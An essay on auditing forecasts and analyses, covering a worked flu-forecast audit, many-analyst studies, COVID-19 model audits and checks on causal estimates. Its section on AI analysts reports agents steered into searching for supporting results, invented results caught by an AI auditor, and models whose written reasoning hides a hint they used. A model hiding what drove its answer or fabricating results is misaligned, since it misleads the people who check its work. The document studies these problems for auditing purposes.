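An audit examines how a method produced one particular answer, whereas a backtest judges the method by its answers to past questions. An audit can therefore start before anyone knows the outcome. Audits involve several kinds of checks, and each catches errors that the others miss. A forecast that its author calls "audited" may have passed only one of them.

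### One forecast, six layers

Suppose flu admissions to a city's hospitals have been growing by 20% a week and reach 100 in the week ending 1 November. That day, a forecaster predicts 249 admissions in the week ending 29 November. According to its description, the forecaster's model assumes 20% growth for another four weeks.

The auditor first needs proof that the forecast dates from 1 November. Publishing it that day on a site that records dates is enough. A forecaster who wants to keep it private can instead publish its hash, a short string computed from the file. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Once the forecaster releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. (The file should include some random characters, or a reader could discover the forecast by hashing every number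 up to 1,000.) Cryptographers call this a commitment. It prevents the forecaster from changing the forecast later, but the forecaster could have committed to twenty forecasts, from 110 to 300, and revealed only the most accurate. To catch that, the auditor needs a list of all the forecaster's commitments.

The auditor next checks the data's provenance, or where it came from, and finds that the hospitals did report 100 admissions on 1 November. This rules out invented figures, typing errors and later revisions. But if the hospitals started testing more patients in October, some of the 20% growth may only reflect the extra testing, and matching the figures to their source won't show this.

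The auditor then reruns the code on the same data and gets 249 again. This shows that the number came from the code and that nobody adjusted it by hand.

The auditor finds an error in the forecast by comparing the code with the description. The code applies the growth five times instead of the four described, so it gives 249 (100 × 1.2⁵) instead of 207 (100 × 1.2⁴). Reproduction could not have revealed the error, because rerunning the code repeats it.

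With the code corrected, the auditor can test how sensitive the 207 is to the assumption of 20% growth. Growth of 10% gives 146 admissions and 30% gives 286. If growth instead slows by 5 percentage points each week, reaching zero in the fourth, the answer is 133. These calculations show how much the assumption matters but not which growth rate is right. (For a causal estimate, the assumption to vary is often the strength of a hidden confounder.)

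Validation compares a model's output with what actually happened. Suppose the auditor runs the model on eight past winters and its four-week forecasts are too high in seven of them. Constant growth is then probably a bad assumption, even though the code now implements it correctly. A model that passed this test could still fail this winter if a new strain spreads differently.

### What other analysts would have found

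An audit of one analysis doesn't show what an equally careful analyst would have concluded from the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not.

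Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their peers' ratings of each analysis readily explained the differences in results, which suggests that expert review would not have picked out one answer. Some of the spread may have arisen because the teams interpreted the question differently. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study with several analysts, cites a reanalysis that found four interpretations of what the teams analyzing the referee data were supposed to estimate.

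Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from a total of 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams submitted two conclusions, one for each measure of immigration. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of the 89 conclusions, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. Recorded design decisions and the researchers' characteristics explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

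The disagreement looks smaller if we compare effect sizes. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the estimates were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a tiny effect can be significant, and much of the unexplained variation may be ordinary statistical error. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, adds that the teams tested several hypotheses, because the data included two measures of immigration and six of policy support. In their *Reply to Mathur et al.* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke accept the point about effect sizes, but note that many teams still concluded that the hypothesis was supported. That disagreement matters to a reader who sees only one team's conclusion.

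The study also shows why checking the code matters. Some teams' results and conclusions changed after the organisers found coding mistakes, or code that didn't match the intended model. Later work on the same data seems to have had a similar problem. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported that teams who favoured immigration found more positive effects than teams who opposed it. A preprint, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the paper's numbers but found that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the claim. Correcting the error made the association statistically insignificant. If the preprint is right, the original analysis was reproducible even though its code was wrong, as with the flu forecast.

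AI agents have made these studies much cheaper. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one on referees. They specified exactly which quantity to estimate, and a separate AI auditor checked each run for invalid methods and invented results. Two thirds of the runs passed, but their results still varied widely. Their estimates ranged from negative to positive on whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology better.

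The agents' conclusions also depended heavily on their instructions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to try different analyses until one supported it. The share reporting support differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 21% of the runs in the first group and 57% in the second, which reduced the prompts' influence but did not remove it. An auditor may also overlook choices missing from its checklist. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered didn't fit their fixed list of categories, and in one example such a choice changed the conclusion.

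In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to audit ten published papers from a management journal. The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten, as expected, since Gao and Xiao had chosen papers whose data and code made this possible. The agents then listed alternative choices, discarded those that a separate agent judged invalid and, for most analyses, ran between 108 and 243 versions. A conclusion survived a version if the effect had the published direction and was significant at the 5% level. Depending on the paper, the main conclusion survived in 0% to 78% of versions, and in six papers it survived in fewer than 20%.

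This standard is strict, and counting significant results can exaggerate disagreement, as it did in the immigration study. In nine of the ten papers, the direction of the main effect held in at least 64% of versions. Agents also decided which alternatives were valid, and Gao and Xiao caution that a result sensitive to such choices is not necessarily wrong. But the most and least robust papers would both have passed a check that only tested whether their results could be reproduced.

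AI analysts may also miss alternatives that people would try. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents to analyse trading in a stock market fund, and all of them estimated changes over time by fitting a trend. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams used a different approach, based on relative changes. The agents' agreement was therefore poor evidence that fitting a trend was the only reasonable choice.

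### When the forecaster is a language model

Now suppose a language model makes the flu forecast. It gives a 60% chance of more than 200 admissions in the week ending 29 November, which is the average of ten runs. Xu and colleagues describe such a forecaster as a loop. In each run, the model starts from a state s₀, which contains the question and the available information. At step k it chooses an action aₖ, such as a web search, receives a result oₖ, and updates its state:

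aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ), sₖ₊₁ = u(sₖ, aₖ, oₖ).

Here π gives the model's probability of choosing each action, and u is the rule for updating the state. Another rule turns the final state into a forecast.

Developers can log nearly all of this. An auditor of the flu forecast should receive the exact question and resolution rule, the prompt, the model version and settings, saved copies of the pages the model read, and all ten answers. But the log can't show why the model produced 60% rather than 40%. That depends on π, which comes from billions of learned numbers called weights. An auditor can't read these weights the way they can read the line of code that sets growth to 20% in the simple flu model.

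Reproduction also becomes less exact. The auditor can recompute the average of the ten saved answers and get exactly 60%, but new runs will vary. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had six models write code for the same data analysis and found differences even between runs with identical settings, so the auditor should compare averages. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the averages of two sets of ten runs should differ by less than about 9 points 95% of the time. A new average of 55% would be consistent with the original forecast, while 40% would be a sign that the model, the prompt or the pages have changed. If the company has withdrawn the model, outsiders may be unable to run this test.

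Published descriptions often omit details that an auditor needs. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the software that controls the agent's actions. An auditor can also remove a component to test whether it does what the description implies. Xu and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which several forecasting systems were at least as accurate without their language model.

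### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor could use this text in place of the missing line of code only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to put a hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models frequently used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that change the reasoning itself, either by inserting errors or by replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

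Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the test used only one type of hint and one exam.

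In the flu forecast, the model may need to write out steps to calculate that 20% growth leads to 207 admissions. The step that most needs explaining is how it turns that figure into a probability of 60%, and the model may not need to write out any steps to do this.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing it. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes altering the factors given as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If the reasoning relies on 20% growth, the auditor can change the admissions data to show 5% growth, which gives only 122 admissions, and ask again. If the average forecast stays near 60%, growth was not decisive. If it falls, growth matters, but so might something missing from the stated reasoning, such as a betting price on one of the pages. The auditor can remove the price and ask again,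 but can only test influences that somebody has thought of.

Written reasoning is therefore safer to treat as a set of claims to check than as a record of how the model reached its answer. A false statistic is a reason to doubt the forecast, although the forecast may not depend on it. Sound reasoning is only limited reassurance because, as Xu and colleagues note, agents can reach conclusions that their earlier steps don't support. The text can still be useful, as it was to the model that Yuan and colleagues trained to revise forecasts.

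### The value of unverified assumptions

Stating an assumption can be useful even if nobody can verify it, because other people can then dispute it. If the flu forecaster states that growth will stay at 20%, a doctor who knows that schools are about to close can suggest 10% instead and calculate 146 admissions. If the forecaster publishes only the forecast of 207 admissions, the doctor can say that it looks high but can't tell where they disagree.

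*Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* recommends that funders require transparency and reproducibility when a model has direct consequences for policy. It also argues that epidemiologists alone should not set the standards for these models, because value judgments affect which interventions epidemiologists consider.

One objection is that documentation can lead people to trust a forecast more than they should. The standards in that paper concern software, and a model could meet all of them and still assume the wrong growth rate. A minister who sees a long technical report, or a CODECHECK certificate confirming that an outsider reran the code, may think that someone has checked the forecast itself. Published assurances can mislead experts too. Five of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao studied included claims of a kind of robustness that the agents did not find in the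 paper's data.

This is a good argument against using a single "audited" label, but a weak argument against disclosing data and code. Gao and Xiao's agents could test those assurances only because the papers' data and code were available. An audit of the flu forecast should say which layers it covered and report the range from 133 to 286 alongside the figure of 207.

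## Outside audits of COVID-19 epidemic models

In March 2020 governments had to decide within days whether to close schools and keep people at home, and much of their advice came from epidemic models that few outsiders had examined. Over the next year, other researchers reran, stress-tested and rebuilt several of those models. We can compare their findings with the models' errors.

### Report 9 and the half-million figure

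The best-known case began on 16 March 2020, when a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which had already informed UK policy. The team adapted a simulation it had developed for influenza. The simulation fills a virtual country with people who live in households, attend schools and go to work, and infected people can pass the virus to those they meet. One of its main inputs is R0, the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune. The team used 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

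The table gives some of their results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4.

| Strategy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing for over-70s, for three to four months | about 250,000 | about 60,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 87,000 | 11,000 |
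| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 13,000 | 1,800 |

The last two rows cover two years. In both, the government imposes general distancing and closures when intensive care units diagnose 100 new cases in a week, and lifts them when the weekly number falls to 25. Great Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive care beds at most, so only the last of these strategies kept demand within capacity. The UK government announced a lockdown a week later, on 23 March.

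The actual death toll can't show whether the figure of 510,000 deaths was right. Ferguson and colleagues gave it for a case they called unlikely, in which the government did nothing and people did not change their behaviour, and neither condition held. Estimates of how many lives the measures saved can't test it either. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* describes an estimate that compares observed deaths with the number a model predicts without any measures. Because the no-measures number comes from a model, the comparison can't test whether such a number is right.

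An auditor could still have checked where the 510,000 came from. The team expected 81% of people to catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected to die. Great Britain has about 65 million people, and

0.81 × 65 million × 0.009 ≈ 470,000,

which is close to the answer from the full simulation. The figure therefore depends mostly on the death rate, for which the team gave a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the total in proportion gives a range of roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. If demand for intensive care scaled the same way, its peak would still have been about 80,000 beds at the lower end, so the case for strong measures did not depend on the exact number.

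### Bugs, random numbers and CODECHECK

Imperial did not publish its code with the report. In April it released CovidSim, a version the team had reworked with help from Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) note in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that Imperial had still not released the original code when they wrote.

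*Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020) reports that software engineers called the simulation's code "horrible" and "a buggy mess". They also objected that the program could give different answers when run twice with the same settings. Some variation is normal in a simulation like this, because it uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. But programmers normally fix a starting value for the random numbers, called a seed, so that the same seed always gives the same answer. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether different answers come from a bug or from chance.

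The objection was fair, but it had little bearing on the advice. Rice and colleagues found that total deaths varied by around 5% between runs with different random numbers. In Report 9, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased deaths under isolation, quarantine and general distancing from 47,000 to 110,000. A bug that pushed every run in the same direction could have mattered much more than random variation, so the engineers had good reason to look for one. John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who worked on the release, said the bugs they fixed were generally in parts of the program that the simulations didn't use. Imperial College London, which had an interest in quoting him, does so in *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*.

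Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the simulations for CODECHECK, a project he had co-founded to test whether outsiders can reproduce published computations. CODECHECK (2020) published the result on 29 May as certificate 2020-010. (Unlike a certificate in the computer scientists' sense, it is only a report by someone who did the check.)

Eglen's results were identical to those Ferguson had obtained with the same released code. They differed from the figures in Report 9 itself, mostly by less than 5%. The certificate gives three reasons: the new code was repeatable, the population data had changed slightly, and each new figure was an average of ten runs, where Report 9 had used one. Eglen showed that the released program produces roughly the published numbers, but could not show that either program was free of errors. He did not review the epidemiology,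 according to University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher confirms reproducibility of high-profile Imperial College coronavirus computational model*. The certificate therefore gave no support to an R0 of 2.4, a death rate of 0.9%, or the assumption that distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%.

The certificate was also less useful because it came more than nine weeks after the lockdown began, when countries were already relaxing their restrictions. The method can be faster. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008*, reproduced results from a rival model at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine on 9 April, eight days after the date on the preprint. The computations took several days, but he found the rest mostly straightforward.

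Eglen also certified an Imperial paper on the effects of lockdowns in Europe and an Imperial report on the United States. All four analyses passed, so the check couldn't help anyone decide which to trust. In June, Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, found the European paper easy to reproduce, but Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that Swedish researchers thought the paper's model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support the published conclusions.

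### The assumption that turned out to be wrong

Rice and colleagues, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, went further than Eglen by comparing the model with the epidemic. They reproduced Report 9's main tables and then looked for settings that matched the deaths recorded in Great Britain. The best match had an R0 of 3.0 to 3.5, higher than any value Ferguson and colleagues had tried, and an epidemic that started earlier than the report assumed.

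Rice and colleagues say the model would have produced a good forecast with an R0 of about 3.5, but they chose that value after seeing the deaths, which weakens the result as evidence for the model. They also set every simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and acknowledge that changing other inputs could have produced a similar fit. The exercise shows that the model could describe the first wave, which is much easier than predicting it.

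Could an auditor have spotted the problem in March? Report 9 assumed that infections in the initial phase doubled every five days. Rice and colleagues suggest that the true doubling time for UK cases in early March may have been about three. We can see roughly what this implies for R0 by assuming that each case infects others exactly 6.5 days later, the average interval in Report 9. If infections double every T days, then

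R0 = 2^(6.5/T),

which is about 2.5 for a doubling time of five days and 4.5 for three. Infections actually happen over a range of days, which lowers both numbers. With a standard deviation of four days and a common choice of distribution (the gamma), they become 2.2 and 3.3.

Comparing the assumed growth with British data would have pointed to the error that mattered, even without the code. However, the data were poor because the UK was testing few people. Rice and colleagues don't blame the Imperial team for lacking better values at the time, which seems reasonable. But the team could have shown results for an R0 of 3 or more. These would have hardly changed the forecast of 510,000 deaths, since most people would catch the virus either way, but they would have shown a faster epidemic, with less time to act before hospitals filled up.

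The Edinburgh group also pointed out a strange result in Report 9's tables. In the simulation, isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing for over-70s reduced deaths by 49%. With school and university closures added, the reduction was only 29%, or about 100,000 more deaths. The closures protected young people from infection for three months, so many more of them could catch the virus when the measures ended, and the second wave then spread to older people. The result depends on the measures ending on schedule and no vaccine arriving, so the real epidemic didn't test it.

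A minister choosing between these strategies would have wanted to know this, and anyone could have found it on 16 March by comparing two columns of a table. Rice and colleagues posted *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* on 22 June, and their paper on school closures appeared on 7 October. By then a second wave was under way, and one expert commenting for the Science Media Centre would have preferred predictions of how to control it to an analysis of "historical options".

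### How uncertain the simulation's answers were

Report 9 gave single numbers for most scenarios. A team that included Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, changed many of CovidSim's inputs at once to find out how much those numbers could change. According to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, they selected 60 important inputs after talking to the Imperial team, then adjusted them by up to 20%.

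CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which, such as those for vaccination, had no effect on these simulations. Exploratory runs narrowed a set of 60 inputs to 19 that appeared to matter. The researchers then gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, both of which combined isolation, quarantine, distancing and school closures.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated themselves. The last two depend on how people respond to policy, which nobody could have measured in advance.

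The team compared uncertainty in the inputs and in predicted deaths using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the stricter scenario, it averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for predicted deaths, so the simulation about tripled the uncertainty. In the other scenario, the simulation about doubled it.

Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The 3,000 runs averaged almost double that, and a few gave five or six times as many. This audit found a serious fault in the report, because its readers could not have known that 8,700 was near the low end of what the same model would produce with other reasonable inputs.

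Even this wider range didn't include the actual number of deaths, which was clearly above what the stricter scenario predicted. One likely reason is that the researchers varied 19 inputs but kept R0 fixed within each scenario, at 2.4 or 2.6. Rice and colleagues had to change R0 to match the data. Another likely reason is that neither scenario quite matched what happened. Rice and colleagues note that Ferguson and colleagues never specifically modelled the lockdown that the UK adopted. The gap between predicted and actual deaths therefore doesn't show exactly how wrong the model was about the policies it did cover.

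Nature first reported the findings on 13 November 2020, according to CWI's *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations*, and the full paper followed in February 2021. The findings came too late for the first lockdown but could still help governments interpret later projections. The researchers could audit the model only because Imperial had released its code, and they pointed out that the code for other models in government briefings was still not public.

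### Rebuilding a model from its description

Another team checked the London School's model without running its code. They wrote a new program from the published description to see whether it favoured the same policies. The original model divides the population into groups by age and stage of illness and tracks the size of each group. The new one simulates individual people, so an error in the original code, or a distortion caused by modelling groups, would be unlikely to appear in both.

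The group simulated only Rutland, a county of about 39,700 people. This was reasonable because the original model treats the UK's 186 counties and similar areas as separate epidemics and adds up the results. The group reports that the rebuilt model reproduced the original's main policy results. A failure to reproduce them would have shown that either the original was wrong or its description was too incomplete to check.

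The rebuilding tested the reasoning from assumptions to results but not the assumptions themselves. The new program took its contact rates, policy effects and R0 values from the original, so an error in any of these would have affected both models in the same way. The London School's model did allow for a wide range of R0. It drew a new value for each run from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.68 and a standard deviation of 0.57, which puts about a fifth of the runs between 3.0 and 3.5. The group worked from a description that appeared after the lockdown had started, so this audit also came too late to inform the decision to lock down.

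### The IHME model

Outsiders found the faults in another influential model much sooner. On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began publishing projections of deaths and hospital demand for every US state. The US government paid close attention to them.

The first version of the model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths, using data from places where the epidemic was further along, and extended the curve into the future. It did not simulate infection. *Caution Warranted* (2020), an editorial published online in a medical journal on 14 April, objected that the model had no basis in how the virus spreads and urged policymakers to be careful with its projections.

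Anyone could work out the consequences of the curve's shape. Suppose deaths rise from 100 a day to 1,000 in three weeks and then peak. A symmetrical curve brings them back to 100 a day three weeks later. But if distancing reduces the number of people each case infects only to 0.9, and successive infections are 6.5 days apart, there will still be about 710 deaths a day three weeks after the peak, and the curve will badly underestimate total deaths.

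Other critics tested the forecasts directly. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared daily deaths in each state with IHME's 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time. University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths poorly predicted by IHME model* (2020) reported on 14 April that only 30% of states were inside their intervals, so about 35 of the 50 were outside, where we would expect two or three. Many states can fall outside on the same day for a shared reason, such as slow reporting across the country, so one day's result would be weak evidence. But across the comparisons in *Learning as We Go*, between 51% and 76% of states were outside.

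Both criticisms proved right within weeks. In mid-April the model projected about 60,000 US deaths by early August, and the official count passed that number before the end of April. On 20 May IHME published *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020). By then it had added a simulation of transmission to its method.

Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that the early projections described how the epidemic would unfold under certain assumptions and were not meant to forecast what would actually happen. On this reading, deaths above the projection don't refute the model if states failed to meet the assumptions, and the projections were a warning that things could be even worse. This is a reasonable defence of the long-range totals, but not of the intervals for daily deaths, because distancing today has almost no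 effect on deaths tomorrow.

Later forecasts were more accurate. Among global models released in June, IHME's new model had the lowest median error for cumulative deaths four weeks ahead, at 6.4%, compared with 6.5% for a rival. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021), which IHME researchers co-wrote, found median errors of 7% to 13% at six weeks for models released in October. These percentages make the forecasts look better than they were, because cumulative deaths include people who had already died when the forecasts were made. If 100,000 people have died and another 10,000 die in the next month, a forecast of 3,000 more deaths is off by 70% for that month but by only 6.4% for the total.

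The old curve surprisingly had the smallest median error among models released in April for predicting, six weeks ahead, when deaths would peak. That error was still 23 days, compared with 36 for one of its rivals. The criticism of its shape was useful for anticipating its errors on total deaths, but not how it would compare with other models on every question.

### How many models outsiders could check

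The models in these disputes received unusual attention. Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) tested a wider sample in *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*. They tried to reproduce 100 randomly chosen papers on infectious disease modelling from January 2020 to August 2022 and the 100 most cited from the same period, with seven papers in both groups. They ran each paper's code on two fresh virtual computers, one with Windows and one with Linux, and fixed small problems such as misplaced files. They counted a paper as partly reproducible if they could recover at least one of its graphs or numbers.

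| | Random papers | Most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Provided code | 19 | 48 |
| Fully reproducible | 4 | 11 |
| Partly reproducible | 8 | 22 |

Most of the failures were due to authors not sharing any code. When they had shared it, Henderson and colleagues could reproduce at least some results in about two thirds of cases, but all of them in fewer than a quarter. Instructions made no measurable difference, though the samples were small. Even in journals that required a statement on code availability, only 18 of 34 papers had a working link to the code.

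These data don't show whether the reproducible models were also more accurate. We could use that comparison to judge how much a certificate like Eglen's should raise confidence in a forecast. The comparison would be hard to make because many of the papers estimated what would happen under policies that no government adopted.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub avoided this difficulty by asking for forecasts that would resolve within weeks. From April 2020, it collected dated forecasts with prediction intervals from more than 90 groups in a standard format, so anyone could score them without seeing the code. Of 27 models that regularly forecast deaths up to October 2021, about a third were no more accurate than a simple baseline that projected deaths to continue at their latest level. Most models' 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes, a fault Marchant and colleagues had also found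 in the IHME model's intervals.

The Hub's ensemble, which combined the submissions each week, produced the most consistently accurate forecasts. However, the models' errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as they were one week ahead, so even accurate short-range forecasts would have been limited support for scenarios like Report 9's, which ran for two years.

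## Checks on a causal estimate before any trial

A causal estimate depends partly on outcomes that did not happen, so nobody can check it directly. A randomised trial addresses this problem by letting chance decide who receives a drug. But trials can be slow, expensive or unethical, so people often have to act on estimates from ordinary records of who took the drug and what happened to them. Several checks can expose a wrong estimate from such records before anyone runs a trial.

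### How confounding creates a false effect

The table gives both potential outcomes for eight invented patients: days to recovery with a drug, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). The drug does not change any patient's recovery time, so its average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is zero.

| Patients | Illness | Took the drug | Y(1) | Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | Severe | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Dev | Severe | No | 10 | 10 |
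| Ella | Mild | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Finn, Gita, Hugo | Mild | No | 4 | 4 |

The four patients who took the drug needed 8.5 days on average, and the other four needed 5.5, so the drug seems to delay recovery by three days. In general,

observed difference = average effect on the treated + [E(Y(0) | treated) − E(Y(0) | untreated)].

The bracket is the bias from confounding. Here the effect is 0 and the bracket is 8.5 − 5.5 = 3.

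A researcher who knows how ill each patient was can remove this bias by comparing like with like. Severe cases take 10 days with or without the drug, and mild cases take 4. This works only if, among equally ill patients, nothing else that affects recovery influenced who took the drug. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, write the assumption as

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⫫ D | X,

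which means that among people with the same measured characteristics X, the treatment D is independent of the potential outcomes. Researchers usually call it "no unmeasured confounding". The comparison also needs both treated and untreated people at each value of X.

### Two stories behind one table

In a hypothetical set of hospital records, 2,000 patients have the same age, sex and diagnosis. Heart attacks occurred in 400 of the 1,000 who took a drug and in 200 of the 1,000 who did not take it, so the risk ratio is 2.

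In one story, doctors chose who got the drug more or less at random, and it doubled the risk. In another, the drug does nothing, but doctors preferred it for frail patients and nobody recorded frailty:

| Heart attacks | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 375 of 750 | 125 of 250 |
| Not frail | 25 of 250 | 75 of 750 |
| All patients | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |

Frail patients in this story have a 50% risk and the others have a 10% risk, with or without the drug. The records contain only the bottom row, which is the same in both stories. Data on a million more patients would make those proportions more precise but would not show which story is true. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states more generally that researchers cannot use the data to validate the assumption.

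*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) calls an effect identifiable if the assumed causal structure lets an analyst express it in terms of what the data can show. In the second story, the drug's effect is identifiable only if somebody records frailty. The available checks can therefore only test consequences of the assumptions, and a wrong estimate can pass all of them.

### Testing what the assumptions imply

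A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and it can imply that two variables are independent once a third is held fixed. If a drug affects strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and nothing else links them, the diagram is drug → blood pressure → stroke. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those on the drug should have strokes as often as those off it, and a clear difference would refute the diagram.

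A pass is much weaker evidence. If doctors prescribe the drug because of a patient's blood pressure and the drug does nothing, the diagram is drug ← blood pressure → stroke, which implies the same independence. The check is also useless for the heart attack records, which contain only two variables. These are related in both stories, so there is no independence to test.

Another check uses a negative control, which is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounders can. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues compared older Americans who had received a flu vaccine with those who had not. The vaccinated group's risk of death was 44% lower during the flu season, but it was already 61% lower before the season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent. Evidently, healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

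This failure proves that there was bias, but doesn't show how large it was during the season. If the bias had stayed the same, the vaccine would have raised the risk of death by about 44% (0.56/0.39), which is hard to believe, so the bias probably shrank over time. A pass would have been reassuring about general frailty, but would not have ruled out a confounder that matters only when flu is circulating, such as how often people met infected grandchildren.

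Placebo tests apply the same idea to dates and groups. Say a region introduces a carbon price in 2024 and its annual emissions fall from 100 to 88 million tonnes, while those of a neighbour without one fall from 80 to 76. A difference-in-differences analysis estimates the effect as

(88 − 100) − (76 − 80) = −8 million tonnes.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that emissions in each region would have fallen by 4 million tonnes without the carbon price. An analyst can check this with a placebo date, by pretending that the price began in 2022 and using only data from before 2024. The analyst can also use a placebo group, which is a sector that the price exempts, such as farming. Both placebo estimates should be close to zero. Even if they are, the original estimate could still be wrong if a large factory closed in 2024 for a reason unrelated to the price.

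Noisy data also make these tests easy to pass. If the placebo estimate is −3 with a standard error of 3, it is not significantly different from zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −9 to 3, which includes the entire estimated effect of −8. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, give a similar warning about insignificant differences in earlier trends. They also check the gap between a policy's announcement and its start, because firms may act early, which would make a placebo test on those months fail even if the policy worked.

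### Specifying the trial one would have run

In target trial emulation, which Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, researchers first write the protocol for a randomised trial that would answer their question. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how to assign them, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcomes to measure, which effect to estimate and how to analyse the data. The researchers then follow the protocol as closely as they can using existing records.

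This can prevent errors that have nothing to do with hidden confounders. Imagine that 20 of 100 patients die within three months of diagnosis, before anyone starts a certain drug. Of the 80 survivors, 40 start the drug and 40 do not. The drug does nothing, and five patients in each group die over the next year. An analyst who follows treated patients from the start of treatment, and everyone else from diagnosis, will find 5 deaths among 40 treated patients (12.5%) and 25 among 60 untreated ones (42%), so the drug will appear to reduce the risk of death by 70%.

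Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias, because patients had to survive long enough to start the drug before they could count as treated. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses the same mismatch in starting times as an example and fixes it by giving both groups a common "time zero". If follow-up starts at three months for everyone, each group has 5 deaths among 40 patients.

Trial emulation "approximates but does not replicate randomization", according to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025). Even with a common starting time, *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) notes, test results during treatment can affect what doctors prescribe next, which creates new confounding. Comparing options that doctors settle at the start, such as two kinds of immediate surgery, avoids this problem, but the doctors may still have chosen between them for reasons that nobody recorded.

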